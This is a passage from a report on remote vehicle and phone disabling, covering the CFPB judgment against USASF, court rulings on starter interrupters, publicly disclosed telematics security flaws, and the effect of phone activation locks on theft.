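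The CFPB did not say how many disable commands the company sent in total, so the error rate is unknown. It would be one in ten if the total was 75,000 and one in a hundred if it was 750,000.

According to the complaint, about 64,000 people bought one kind of insurance from U.S. Auto Sales between February 2017 and August 2021, so the company had at least that many customers. There were therefore fewer than 12 known wrongful disables per 100 borrowers over the whole period, and probably far fewer, since other customers did not buy the insurance. Some borrowers may have had their cars wrongfully disabled more than once. This rate is per borrower over several years, so it cannot be compared directly with the yearly rate in the invented robot example.

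Comparing disables with repossessions gives a better sense of how remote control affects the number of mistakes. The CFPB identified 82 wrongful repossessions at USASF, about one for every 90 wrongful disables. The company normally repossessed a car only after 60 days and had to send someone to take it, but it could disable a car after five days by sending a command. A disable is milder than a repossession, as Hudson says, but a lender that can disable cars so easily will do it much more often, including to people who would never have faced repossession.

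JD Supra reports that CFPB examinations in the first half of 2022 found servicers activating starter interrupters in the cars of borrowers who were not past due, so USASF may not have been unusual.

### The judgment against USASF

USASF filed for bankruptcy on August 25, 2023, about three weeks after the CFPB sued, and never answered the complaint. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia therefore ruled against it by default. A defendant who defaults is treated as admitting the facts in the complaint, so they were never tested at trial. The main figures are still fairly strong evidence because USASF had admitted them to the CFPB during the investigation.

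Judge Victoria Calvert had to decide whether those facts amounted to an unfair practice. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Calvert found that borrowers had no reason to expect wrongful disabling, and wrote that any "minute benefit" in lower financing costs would be "drastically outweighed" by the instability such conduct caused. Her ruling covers wrongful activations and the company's other unlawful practices, but it does not establish that disabling the car of a borrower in default is unfair.

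The CFPB asked for $500 for each wrongful disable, $100 for each day of false warning tones and $5,000 for each wrongful repossession. In August 2024 Judge Calvert refused to accept these amounts because they came from the agency's lawyers, and asked for expert evidence. An auto finance specialist then testified that the amounts were conservative estimates of the harm to a typical borrower. In November 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia awarded $32.6 million in relief for consumers and a $10 million civil penalty.

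| Reason for the award | Amount | Share of consumer relief |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings | $21,250,300 | 65% |
| Wrongful disables | $3,760,266 | 12% |
| Wrongful repossessions | $508,800 | 2% |
| Insurance refunds, with interest | $7,108,323 | 22% |

The court held USASF liable for all five practices in the complaint but awarded no money for two of them, the double billing and the misapplied loan payments. More than three quarters of the award was for misuse of starter interrupters.

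False warnings account for most of the award because they were so common. At $100 a day, their share represents about 212,500 days of false tones, or roughly three days for each of the 71,000 warnings. The court accepted that two days of false warnings could cause a borrower $200 worth of distress and wasted time, compared with $500 for losing the use of the car, although designers may think of a warning as a harmless step before disabling.

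A flat $500 for a "typical" disable also averages over very different events. It may be generous for someone who was at home all day and far too little for someone who lost a job or could not reach a hospital. The harm from disabling a household robot would vary even more, since one owner might use it for laundry and another might need it to get out of bed.

Borrowers may receive much less than the court awarded. USASF had stopped operating, and in bankruptcy unsecured creditors share whatever is left in proportion to their claims. The $10 million penalty ranks behind those creditors, so it does not reduce the borrowers' share. If a robot company wrongly disabled its customers' machines and then failed, those customers could also receive much less than they were owed, unless the company had insurance or had set money aside.

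### Is disabling a car the same as repossessing it?

Much of the law on starter interrupters depends on this question, because legislators wrote the older protections for borrowers with repossession in mind. After a default, American law generally lets a secured lender take back a car without going to court, a practice called self-help, as long as nobody breaches the peace. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind these state laws, also lets a lender disable "equipment" without removing it, but its definition of equipment excludes goods bought mainly for personal or family use.

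Lenders therefore rely largely on the borrower's consent in the loan contract. *No Go*, a law journal article on the devices, says that borrowers often give this consent in fine print, but that courts would probably accept it as a defense. The defense is weaker when the borrower has made every payment, because the lender then has no breach of contract to respond to. The article also argues that stranding someone in an unsafe place, or shutting off a car in traffic, could breach the peace.

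Wisconsin has given the clearest answer on whether disabling a car counts as repossessing it. Its Department of Financial Institutions concluded in 2012 that disabling a vehicle "has the same result as taking possession", so a lender that disables a car before it has the right to repossess is carrying out an improper repossession. The department also noted that the borrower remains responsible for the disabled car, which may get parking tickets or block a driveway. A disabled humanoid robot could similarly leave its owner with a heavy machine blocking a doorway.

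Nevada law was less clear when Smith's lender disabled her car. Creditors could not repossess a car until a payment was 30 days late, but disabling it with a starter interrupter did not technically count as repossession. In 2017 legislators considered banning the devices but instead passed a law restricting their use. Lenders must obtain written consent, certify that the device is properly installed and provide a way to restart the car in an emergency. They may not disable a car while it is operating or before a payment is 30 days overdue, and they must delete location data after 180 days.

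Lenders have chosen much shorter delays where the law allowed them to:

| Lender or rule | Time from due date to disabled car |
|---|---|
| Ed's Used Car Rental, Pennsylvania, 2025 | 1 day |
| C.A.G. Acceptance, in Bolender's case, 2014 | 3 days or less |
| USASF, Southeast | 5 days |
| Yam's Choice Plus Autos, Arkansas, early 2000s | 7 to 10 days |
| Nevada law since 2017 | At least 30 days |

A longer delay gives the lender time to correct its records and the borrower time to object. At USASF, a 30-day wait could have prevented many wrongful disables, but not those caused by longer-lasting mistakes such as double billing, which the company often took more than 60 days to correct. Other states have been more permissive. CBS News reported in 2014 that California had legalized the devices for buy here, pay here dealers, and that provisions in Connecticut and Colorado appeared to endorse them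 in some situations.

Federal law separately protects members of the armed forces. If they made a payment on a car before entering active duty, a creditor needs a court order to repossess it during that service. Orrick, advising lenders in 2014, saw good arguments that disabling a car was not repossession but warned that courts had not settled the point. In one earlier settlement over repossessions, a financial institution had to pay each affected borrower $10,000 plus any equity lost in the car. Regulators demand such payments even if the creditor did not know that the borrower was on active duty, so an automatic payment lock needs to check military status before it disables a car. USASF had such a check for repossessions, but the CFPB alleged that it still took at least four cars from people on active duty.

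### Disabling a car during bankruptcy

Under bankruptcy law, it largely doesn't matter whether disabling a car counts as repossession. When someone files for bankruptcy, an "automatic stay" immediately stops creditors from trying to collect. The stay bars any act "to exercise control over property of the estate", and a lender can control a car without taking it away.

In *Toni B. Hampton v. Yam's Choice Plus Autos, Inc* (2005), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas applied this rule to a device that nobody could operate remotely. Toni Hampton had bought a 1988 Chrysler that needed a new five-digit code every 30 days. After she filed for bankruptcy in October 2002, the dealer's employees sometimes refused to give her a code or gave her one that did not work, and the working codes rarely lasted more than two weeks. She was often late for work, and once the car stranded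 her at a gas station at 12:45 a.m. and she had to leave it there overnight.

The dealer argued that any wrong codes were accidental. Judge Audrey Evans considered this irrelevant because the dealer had violated the stay simply by making Hampton call for a code each month. It could have complied by mailing her the codes. Evans did not object to the device being in the car, but held that creditors must make sure such devices do not keep bankrupt customers from using their cars. She awarded Hampton $2,752.86 for rides, lost pay, towing and a cell phone, plus legal fees. She declined to add punitive damages because the dealer had 21 other bankrupt customers with the device and knew of no problems with theirs.

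The decision in *Evans* matters for any machine that stops unless someone renews its permission to run. A company can wrongfully disable such a machine by doing nothing, and the court made the company responsible for preventing that. Another bankruptcy ruling, *Crawford v. Credit Acceptance Corp. (In re Crawford)*, extended this responsibility to maintenance. According to ABI's summary, a creditor that failed to repair a disabling device had willfully violated the stay and owed damages.

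In a more recent case, Roy Glenn, a 77-year-old disabled veteran, filed for bankruptcy on October 31, 2025, and did not make the car payment due the next day. On November 2 he phoned Ed's Used Car Rental and told it about the bankruptcy. The company disabled his car by remote command that morning and did not restore it until November 4, even though his lawyer had faxed confirmation on November 3. Before it was restored, Glenn had rented another car to get to a medical appointment.

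In *In re Roy A. Glenn*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled in April 2026 that Ed's had willfully violated the stay. Judge Patricia Mayer awarded $499 for the rental car, $3,680 for legal fees and $25,000 in punitive damages. A manager with 28 years at the company had testified that, to her knowledge, bankruptcy had never applied to any of its cars.

Ed's said it had doubted Glenn because many customers falsely claim to have filed. Mayer answered that wrongly believing Glenn would have let him drive for a few more days without paying, whereas wrongly disbelieving him broke federal law and left him without a car. A company that disables robots over debts could apply the same reasoning and leave a robot running whenever the facts are in doubt.

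The stay may protect borrowers less when the lender disabled the car before the bankruptcy. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *City of Chicago v. Fulton* that a creditor does not violate this part of the stay merely by keeping property it already holds. This part prohibits "affirmative acts" that change the situation that existed when the bankruptcy was filed. A lender could argue that leaving a disabled car disabled changes nothing. Mayer called that argument "shaky" but did not need to decide it. *Fulton* also weakens part of the reasoning in Hampton's case, because Evans had relied on earlier rulings that required creditors to return repossessed cars.

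Few borrowers have taken lenders to court over these devices. Hudson told KCUR in 2014 that he had expected several lawsuits but had seen fewer than ten cases since the late 1990s. One reason may be that the sums are small. Glenn's direct loss was less than a seventh of his legal fees, and he could recover those fees only because bankruptcy law allows it. A borrower also has to prove a loss. In a 2007 case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina, a PassTime device had disabled a bankrupt man's car, but he offered no evidence that the shutdown had caused damages or even bothered him.

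### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Borrowers depend more on public agencies when private lawsuits are rare, but federal oversight has weakened since the USASF judgment. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) predicted that it would remain limited that year, particularly for midsize and independent car lenders, while state attorneys general continued to bring cases. The Federal Trade Commission still sent warning letters to nearly 100 car dealers in the first half of 2026, according to Troutman's *Speaking Engagements*, which also describes a wave of state actions over unfair and deceptive practices.

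New York strengthened its consumer protection law in December 2025. Mondaq's *Auto Loan Origination and Servicing* explains that the attorney general can now sue companies for unfair or abusive practices, and that consumers can sue over deceptive or abusive ones. The law mostly addresses hidden fees and expensive loans rather than starter interrupters. But the CFPB's case against USASF was based entirely on unfairness, so New York's attorney general could now bring a similar case without waiting for a federal agency.

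## Misused accounts, breached servers and shared keys

The lenders in these cases misused starter interrupters they controlled. Other people with no claim on the car have gained the same control. Some used a colleague's password or kept access to a former partner's vehicle. Security researchers have also found flaws that would have let an intruder command millions of vehicles.

### A colleague's password in Austin

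Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars with a starter interrupter called WebTeck Plus. Employees logged into a website, which relayed their commands over a pager network to a box behind the dashboard. The box could keep the car from starting or sound its horn but could not stop a moving car, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*.

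The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars* recounts that the dealership laid off Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old employee, in February 2010. It closed his account, but police later accused him of getting back in with a former colleague's password. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a WIRED report that the intruder first searched for particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and started working through it in alphabetical order.

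From mid-February, employees noticed strange changes in their records, including one that showed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur buying a 2009 vehicle. Customers then began calling about cars that would not start and horns that would not stop. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that the dealership at first blamed mechanical problems. This was plausible because used cars often break down and each customer knew only about their own. Some owners disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. Others were stranded at home or at work, paid for tow trucks and lost wages. Employees also discovered that someone had ordered $130,000 worth of parts and equipment from the company that made the devices.

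That company, Pay Technologies, changed all the passwords and gave the dealership a list of the commands it needed to reverse. Police used the system's logs to trace the sessions to Ramos-Lopez. They arrested him in mid-March and charged him with felony breach of computer security, with bond set at $3,000. A dealership official thought he had meant it as a harmless prank. The press accounts date from around the time of the arrest, so they give the police's and the dealership's versions, which no court had yet tested.

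James Krueger, the chief executive of Pay Technologies, objected to the word "hacker" because the intruder had used a valid login. He told F&I Magazine, a trade publication, that dealers were responsible for managing logins and should change them whenever an employee leaves. Some dealers put one person in charge of the system, while others gave the login to hundreds of employees. A former employee who knows a shared password can still log in with it after their own account is closed.

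A limit on the number of commands would have helped even against someone with a valid password. The intruder reached more than 100 of the 1,100 cars before anyone stopped him. If a dealer normally disables a few cars a day, the system could hold any commands beyond that number until a second employee approves them. This would rarely delay a legitimate lock for missed payments.

Krueger also said that this was the only breach of the system, which had hundreds of thousands of units in service. He could count only the breaches that somebody noticed. Texas Auto Center mistook the early complaints for mechanical trouble, so an employee who disabled a single acquaintance's car might never have been discovered.

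### Partners who keep their access

An abusive partner may be able to control a car remotely through their own account. Connected-car apps let a person locate and lock a car by phone, and sometimes start it. Couples often share an account or leave it in one person's name. If they separate, the account holder can keep this access even when the other person has the car. A lender's tracker can also reveal the location of someone who has left an abusive partner, as with the woman whose car a lender repossessed from a shelter.

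In 2023 The New York Times described a Louisiana woman who had left her husband and found that he could still track her Mercedes. She was making the payments, she had a restraining order, and a court had given her sole use of the car. Mercedes refused to remove her husband's access because the loan and title were in his name and the company regarded him as its customer. Better passwords would not have helped her, because the company based access on who owned the account and not on the court's order.

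California addressed this in Senate Bill 1394, which became law in September 2024. Carmakers must give drivers a way to request an end to another person's remote access. The driver submits a restraining order or other evidence of a right to the car, and the company has two business days to act. The law also requires a way to turn off location access from inside the vehicle, so someone who is fleeing does not have to wait for the company to do it.

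Requiring documents helps prevent an abuser who has taken the car from cutting off its rightful owner, but a victim who has not yet been to court may struggle to prove her case, particularly if the title is in her partner's name. The in-car control partly avoids this problem because it only stops location sharing and does not require the company to decide who should have the vehicle.

Household robots would make such disputes more common. Several people may live with one robot while only one of them holds the account, and a partner who moves out might still be able to stop the robot or look through its cameras.

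### Breached servers at Spireon and Subaru

Passwords and shared accounts usually give a person access to one car or one dealer's customers, but a flaw in a telematics company's servers can expose every vehicle the company serves.

Spireon sells tracking and control devices for vehicles, including the LoJack brand. Security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found flaws that gave them full administrator access to its systems. In The Record's *Ferrari, BMW, Rolls Royce, Porsche and more fix vulnerabilities*, the team said it could have sent commands to an estimated 15.5 million vehicles. The article also gives 15.5 million as the number of devices, most of which were in vehicles, so the number of vehicles was probably somewhat lower. An intruder could have unlocked cars, started their engines or disabled their starters. The researchers said they could have disabled the starters of police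 cars and ambulances in several large cities.

Sources disagree about whether Spireon fixed its flaws. Curry told The Record that every company his team had contacted fixed its flaws within a week and that the team had checked the fixes. Spireon said it had "immediately implemented remedial measures to the extent required". But NMFTA, an American trucking association, believed the Spireon flaws were still open and told its members to seek assurances from their suppliers. It inferred this from the researchers' blog post, which mentioned fixes by other companies but not by Spireon. Curry's direct statement is better evidence. Still, the fleets that relied on Spireon could not check the repair themselves, and their trade association could not tell them whether it had happened. None of these accounts describes any malicious use of the flaws.

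Two years later, Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, found a similar problem at Subaru. The customer app was well protected, but the employee website for managing connected cars had a weak password reset and a weak second login check, so an outsider could take over an employee's account. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that this gave access to almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. An intruder could have started or unlocked a car remotely and seen where it had been over the past year, to within five meters.

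The researchers reported the flaw just before midnight on November 20, 2024, and Subaru had fixed it by 4 p.m. the next day. Curry says nobody had exploited it maliciously.

The repair kept outsiders from using the employees' website, but employees still had broad access to customers' cars. Curry notes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a car owner in California without setting off any alarm, because such searches were part of the job. Texas Auto Center had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since any employee's login opened the whole customer list, whether or not that employee had a reason to disable customers' cars.

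The researchers also tested the access on a friend's car, with her permission. They added themselves as authorized users and unlocked the car, and she received no notification of either. The lack of notification would matter just as much in a case of partner abuse, because a driver cannot ask a carmaker to remove a user she does not know about.

### MiCODUS and its built-in password

Some flaws are in the device itself, which makes them harder to repair. The MV720, made by MiCODUS of Shenzhen, China, is a vehicle tracker that costs less than $25 and can cut off a car's fuel on a remote command. The Associated Press reported in *Researchers* in July 2022 that the security firm BitSight had found severe flaws in it. More than 90 percent of users never changed the tracker's default password, and a second password, which users could not change, worked on every device. The web server that controlled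 the trackers also had flaws.

BitSight said an intruder could use the MV720 to cut off fuel to a moving vehicle. This makes it more dangerous than a starter interrupter, which can only block the next start. Losing the engine on a motorway could cause a crash even if the rightful owner sent the command, for example to stop a thief.

MiCODUS claimed that 420,000 customers were using 1.5 million of its devices, although this total may include other models. BitSight found users in 169 countries, including a national military in South America and the operator of a nuclear power plant.

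BitSight had tried to discuss the flaws with MiCODUS since September 2021, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joined in April 2022. Neither succeeded, so CISA published an advisory without a fix to recommend. BitSight told users to disable the tracker until a fix was available, which meant giving up the theft protection they had bought it for. CISA said it knew of no "active exploitation" of the flaws.

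Someone buying a $25 tracker is unlikely to ask whether its manufacturer responds to security reports. But if the company ignores them, the buyer has to either keep using a device that strangers may be able to control or give it up. That choice would be harder with an expensive household robot that someone relies on every day.

### One key for 2.2 million cars

In 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego published a study of six Bluetooth systems that dealers or owners add to cars after manufacture. They found critical flaws in three. The most widespread was an anti-theft device that Acrisure Protection Group sells under the names KARR and SWDS. Dealers in Southern California have fitted it since 2017, mainly to Hondas, Toyotas, Mazdas, Fords and Jeeps. They use it to manage the cars on their lots and then offer it to buyers as a paid extra.

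These devices all relied on the same secret key. Once the researchers had worked it out, they could unlock any car with the device or keep it from starting, from up to about five yards away, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. They could not stop an engine that was already running. The researchers identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles and estimated the total at 2.2 million or more. Some have been resold as far away as Japan.

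The KARR device stayed active even in the cars of buyers who declined the paid service, so a stranger could disable those cars too. Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked* (2026) says around half of the owners don't know the device is there. Borrowers with a starter interrupter, by contrast, have signed a contract that mentions it, even if only in fine print.

The devices also broadcast identifiers over Bluetooth, and hobbyists have recorded the locations of many of them in public databases. Someone could use this data to follow a particular car between parking places without accessing Acrisure's systems.

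Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* that they sent their first report to Acrisure on January 21, 2025. The company met them soon afterwards and took some initial steps, but did not release a full fix until July 20, 2026. Malwarebytes contrasts this with Subaru, which made its repair within a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because Subaru had to change one website while Acrisure had to produce new software for devices in more than two million cars, but this difference does not explain why the software took 18 months.

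Although the software fix has been released, each owner has to download the KARR app and install the update. Techlicious explains that the carmakers cannot send it through their own update systems because the device is not theirs. If half the owners do not know about the device, about 1.1 million cars could remain vulnerable even if everyone else installs the fix. Removing the device is also difficult because a mechanic has to open the dashboard and cut and reconnect wires that run into the ignition system.

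Acrisure describes the risk as low under real-world conditions. KARR Security said it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car (DeGeurin, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, 2026). Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-18411*, 2026). Both assessments can be right, because a severity score measures what an attacker could do with a flaw and how easily, and does not predict how many people will try. The company's evidence is also limited, because the owner gets no alert when someone sends a command, and a driver whose car failed to start would probably suspect the battery.

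The other three systems in the study had robust security, so competing products had already avoided such flaws. The researchers also recommend that a new phone be able to connect only after someone presses a button inside the car. Neither a thief outside a locked car nor someone who had learned the key from another vehicle could do this. Hardware can add this kind of independent check to a remote command. The button would offer less protection against a partner who has been inside the car.

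### One car at a time or the whole fleet

These cases differ most in how many vehicles one person could have disabled, and how quickly the responsible company could close the gap.

| System | Kind of flaw | Possible reach | Repair | Known malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Auto Center | A valid login in the wrong hands | 1,100 cars | New passwords and reversed commands | More than 100 cars |
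| MiCODUS MV720 | Default and shared passwords, server flaws | Up to 1.5 million devices | None by July 2022 | None known to CISA |
| Spireon | Administrator access to central systems | 15.5 million devices | Within a week, according to Curry | None reported |
| Subaru | Weak employee login | Almost all connected Subarus in three countries | About 16 hours | None, according to Curry |
| KARR and SWDS | One key for every device | About 2.2 million cars, each from within five yards | After 18 months, if the owner installs it | None known |

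The Austin case is the only one known to involve malicious disabling, and it required the least technical skill. This suggests that companies should first fix ordinary weaknesses such as shared passwords and former employees' access. The larger flaws came to light because researchers looked for and reported them, and others may remain unreported.

A shared key does not by itself let someone disable a whole fleet at once. The KARR flaw affects 2.2 million cars, but an intruder has to be near each one. Reaching one car every minute, day and night, would take more than four years. A crowded parking lot would speed this up, and the researchers showed that they could set off the horns and lights of several parked cars together. The short range still limits the damage, whereas an intruder in Spireon's systems could have sent commands to cars across the country from one desk. Weaknesses in factory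 immobilizer ciphers are similarly limited, because the thief has to go to the car.

A central server lets an intruder do more damage, but it also makes the damage easier to reverse, provided that the company still controls the server and responds quickly. Pay Technologies could see which cars the intruder had disabled and tell the dealership how to restore them. Subaru protected every customer by repairing one website. When devices are controlled separately, the company may not know which ones an intruder has used, and it has to wait for the owners to update them.

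In an invented example of a fleet-wide failure, a city has 20 ambulances, and each has a 1 percent chance of being out of action on any given day because of an unrelated fault. On average, 0.2 ambulances are unavailable. The city then connects all of them to a telematics server, and on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder uses it to disable the whole fleet:

- added average loss = 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 ambulances a day
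- chance of losing all 20 to unrelated faults = 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰
- chance of losing all 20 through the server = 0.0001, or about once in 27 years

The server raises the average number of unavailable ambulances by only 1 percent, but it makes a day without any ambulances likely within a few decades. Without the server, such a day would practically never happen. The city can send another ambulance when one is unavailable, but not when all of them fail together.

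The same reasoning applies to robots that help people at home. If one robot fails, a care agency can send somebody to take its place for the day. But if an intruder disables every robot of that model, neither the agency nor its competitors will have enough staff. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by dividing its fleet among separate systems with separate keys, so that no single login reaches every machine. It could also make large batches of disable commands wait for approval. Both measures would slow a company that needed to stop every robot because of a dangerous fault. The section on stopping humanoid robots describes security flaws that researchers have found in them.

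## Phone activation locks and phone theft

Apple introduced its activation lock in 2013, and officials in three cities soon credited it with large falls in phone theft. By 2025, according to Apple, 91 percent of British iPhone users had the lock turned on. Yet thieves in London stole more than 80,000 phones in 2024, most of them iPhones.

### What happens when a thief erases a phone

The lock turns on automatically with Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices. Apple's *Activation Lock security* describes what happens if someone later erases the phone and tries to set it up:

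1. The phone displays its setup screens and connects to the internet.
2. It asks an Apple server for an activation certificate, the digital permission it needs to finish setup.
3. If the phone is locked, it asks for the account name and password of the person who turned on the lock.
4. Setup goes no further until the phone has a valid certificate.

Google's equivalent for Android, factory reset protection, also requires proof of ownership before anyone can set up an erased phone.

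Apple makes the check on its server because a thief can erase the phone but not Apple's record of whose account it belongs to. The check works in any country, since an erased iPhone has to contact Apple wherever it is. Intel-based Macs with Apple's T2 security chip add a hardware-level check, in which the chip looks for a valid certificate before it allows the computer to start its normal operating system.

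A phone needs the certificate only during setup, so a server outage would not disable phones already in use. The lock also works without a command reaching the phone, unlike Apple's separate Lost Mode, which requires the owner to send a command that locks the screen and suspends payment cards. Thieves often wrap phones in foil to block such signals, but a buyer eventually has to unwrap the phone and set it up.

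Mobile operators can also block stolen phones by refusing service to those on a shared list. The list identifies each phone by its IMEI, a number assigned to its modem. Darren Scates, head of technology at London's Metropolitan Police, told British MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the operators sharing the list through GSMA, their trade association, make up only about 10 percent of the world's networks. Few are in Africa, the Middle East or the Far East, so a phone blocked by every British network can still work normally in Algeria.

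| Measure | Who applies it | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost Mode | The owner, by remote command | Using the phone as it is | The phone must be connected |
| Activation lock | The maker's server, during setup | Setting up the phone after erasing it | Anyone with the owner's login can release it |
| Network block | Mobile operators | Calls and mobile data on participating networks | Most foreign networks do not participate |

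### The prosecutors' campaign and two state laws

In June 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, launched the Secure Our Smartphones campaign. According to IndustryWeek's *Initiative Takes Aim at Smartphone Theft* (2013), they wanted to end what Schneiderman called an epidemic of violent street crime by getting companies to make stolen phones useless. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, joined them that August.

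Mobile operators resisted kill switches at first. In a statement that Long Island Exchange published, Schneiderman and Gascón accused them of rejecting a proposed kill switch, possibly to protect their profits. Theft did generate sales of replacement phones and insurance. William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University, estimated in 2014 that kill switches could eventually save American consumers $3.4 billion on these purchases.

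Apple released Activation Lock in September 2013, but owners had to turn it on. It became the default a year later, according to PYMNTS. Android phones took longer. Samsung added a lock to a few models, but most manufacturers left it out of the late-2014 version of Android that was supposed to include it, according to Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015).

Minnesota passed the first state law on smartphone antitheft features in May 2014. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, new smartphones made from July 2015 must come with "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, at no cost to the buyer. The law does not define that functionality. MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported that Sean Hollister of The Verge called the law toothless because it does not require a kill switch.

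The second half of the Minnesota law is stricter and targets the market for stolen phones. Dealers in used phones must record each seller's identity, keep the records for three years and film sellers who come into their shops. They may not pay cash or buy from anyone under 18. The police can order a dealer to hold a suspect phone for 30 days. However, the record-keeping rule exempts online marketplaces, and many companies' trade-in programs are exempt from all the resale rules.

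California's law, also from 2014, describes the lock in much more detail. The *Business and Professions Code* (2017) covers smartphones made from July 2015 and sold new in the state. During setup, the phone must prompt its owner to enable a lock that can stop an unauthorized user from calling, texting, using apps or browsing the web. The lock need not block emergency calls or public warnings, so a locked phone can still dial 911. A law on household robots could similarly list functions that should keep working when the robot is locked, such as calling for help when someone falls.

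A retailer that knowingly sells a phone without a compliant lock faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a theft victim who wants to sue needs another legal basis, such as false advertising. If a hacker defeats the lock, the retailer is liable only if the manufacturer had already warned that nobody could fix the flaw. This limit protects shops from liability for software they did not write.

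The law applied only in California, but it led manufacturers to add locks to phones sold worldwide, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. Giving every customer the lock was cheaper than making a separate phone for one state.

### Did the lock reduce theft?

In February 2015 Schneiderman, Gascón and Johnson announced that kill switches had cut phone theft by 50 percent in London, 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York. The three percentages do not measure the same thing, as AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) makes clear:

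| City | Announced fall | What the figure covers | Fall for all phones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 50% | Monthly average of all phone thefts since September 2013 | 50% | Mayor's office |
| San Francisco | 40% | iPhone robberies | 27% | District attorney |
| New York | 25% | iPhone robberies | 16% | City officials |

Some reports did not make this distinction. For example, ITPro's *Smartphone kill switches cut phone theft rates in London* gave San Francisco's 40 percent figure as the fall in smartphone crime in general.

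To judge the lock's overall effect, we also need to know what share of the robberies involved iPhones. Suppose that share was *s* before the lock arrived, and that robberies of other phones then changed by *x* percent. For San Francisco:

−27 = *s* × (−40) + (1 − *s*) × *x*

If robberies of other phones stayed the same, *x* is zero and *s* is 27 ÷ 40, or about 68 percent. If the iPhone share was larger than that, robberies of other phones must have risen, perhaps because thieves switched to them. If it was smaller, robberies of unprotected phones fell too, which suggests that something besides the lock helped reduce robberies. The threshold for New York is 64 percent.

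Earlier figures did show robberies of other phones rising. In the first five months of 2014, robberies involving Apple products in New York fell by 19 percent from a year earlier, according to FindLaw. Thefts and robberies of Samsung phones rose by more than 40 percent, according to AppleInsider's *Police say iOS 7 Activation Lock is significantly reducing thefts*. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) objected in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* that the prosecutors had published percentages without the underlying counts. Total robberies would have risen if thieves had been taking equal numbers of each, but if they had been taking ten Apple devices for every Samsung phone, the Samsung increase would have canceled only about a fifth of the Apple decrease.

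The New York and San Francisco data are reasonable evidence that the activation lock deterred thieves from stealing iPhones, because iPhone robberies fell more than phone robberies overall. They are weaker than the Dutch evidence on car immobilizers, because Apple delivered the lock in a software update to old and new iPhones alike, so protected and unprotected phones can't be separated by date of manufacture. Owners also had to opt in until September 2014, but the lock could still have deterred thieves before then, because a thief can't tell from the outside whether it is on.

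London's claimed halving of phone thefts was the largest of the three drops, but it provides the least evidence about the lock because it covers all phones, and most Android phones didn't have a lock yet. Johnson also gave the police part of the credit, according to the Inquirer's *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*.

According to the best-known national estimates, the number of Americans whose phones were stolen fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. Both numbers come from Consumer Reports surveys and cover all phones. The magazine warned that it had changed its method slightly between the surveys, which could explain part of the drop. The 2013 figure was also unusually high, nearly double that of 2012. If the surveys are right, thieves took more phones in 2014 than in 2012, before the lock was available. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot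 less to thieves* (2026) puts US phone thefts at about 1.4 million in 2023, which would continue the decline if thefts were counted in a similar way.

### London's second wave

Whatever the lock achieved at first, it did not keep phone theft down in London:

| Period | Phone thefts and robberies in London |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 64,000 |
| 2024 | 81,439 |
| 2025 | 71,867 |
| January to August 2025 | 49,136 |
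| January to August 2026 | 39,793 |

The 2023 figure comes from Scates's testimony, and the others come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). At the 2026 rate, the year's total would be just under 60,000, slightly below 2023.

Apple devices accounted for about 80 percent of the phones that Londoners reported stolen. Thieves may have preferred them for their resale value, although Scates pointed out that people also have more reason to report losing an expensive phone. Stolen phones sold on the street for £300 to £400. One export ring, which the police suspected of handling up to 40 percent of London's stolen phones, specifically wanted Apple products. Detectives found evidence of phones selling for up to $5,000 in China, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK's largest phone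 theft crackdown*.

These prices suggest that a locked iPhone still has value. The Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones to find out what had happened to them. The force reported in *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* that 70 percent had the activation lock enabled and 84 percent later connected to Apple's network. Of those that connected, 80 percent did so abroad, most often in Algeria, followed by China.

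The two percentages overlap, so many locked phones must have connected. Even if every one of the unlocked 30 percent did, the other 54 percentage points came from locked phones:

- locked phones that connected = at least 84 − 30 = 54 percent of the sample
- share of locked phones that connected = at least 54 ÷ 70 ≈ 77 percent

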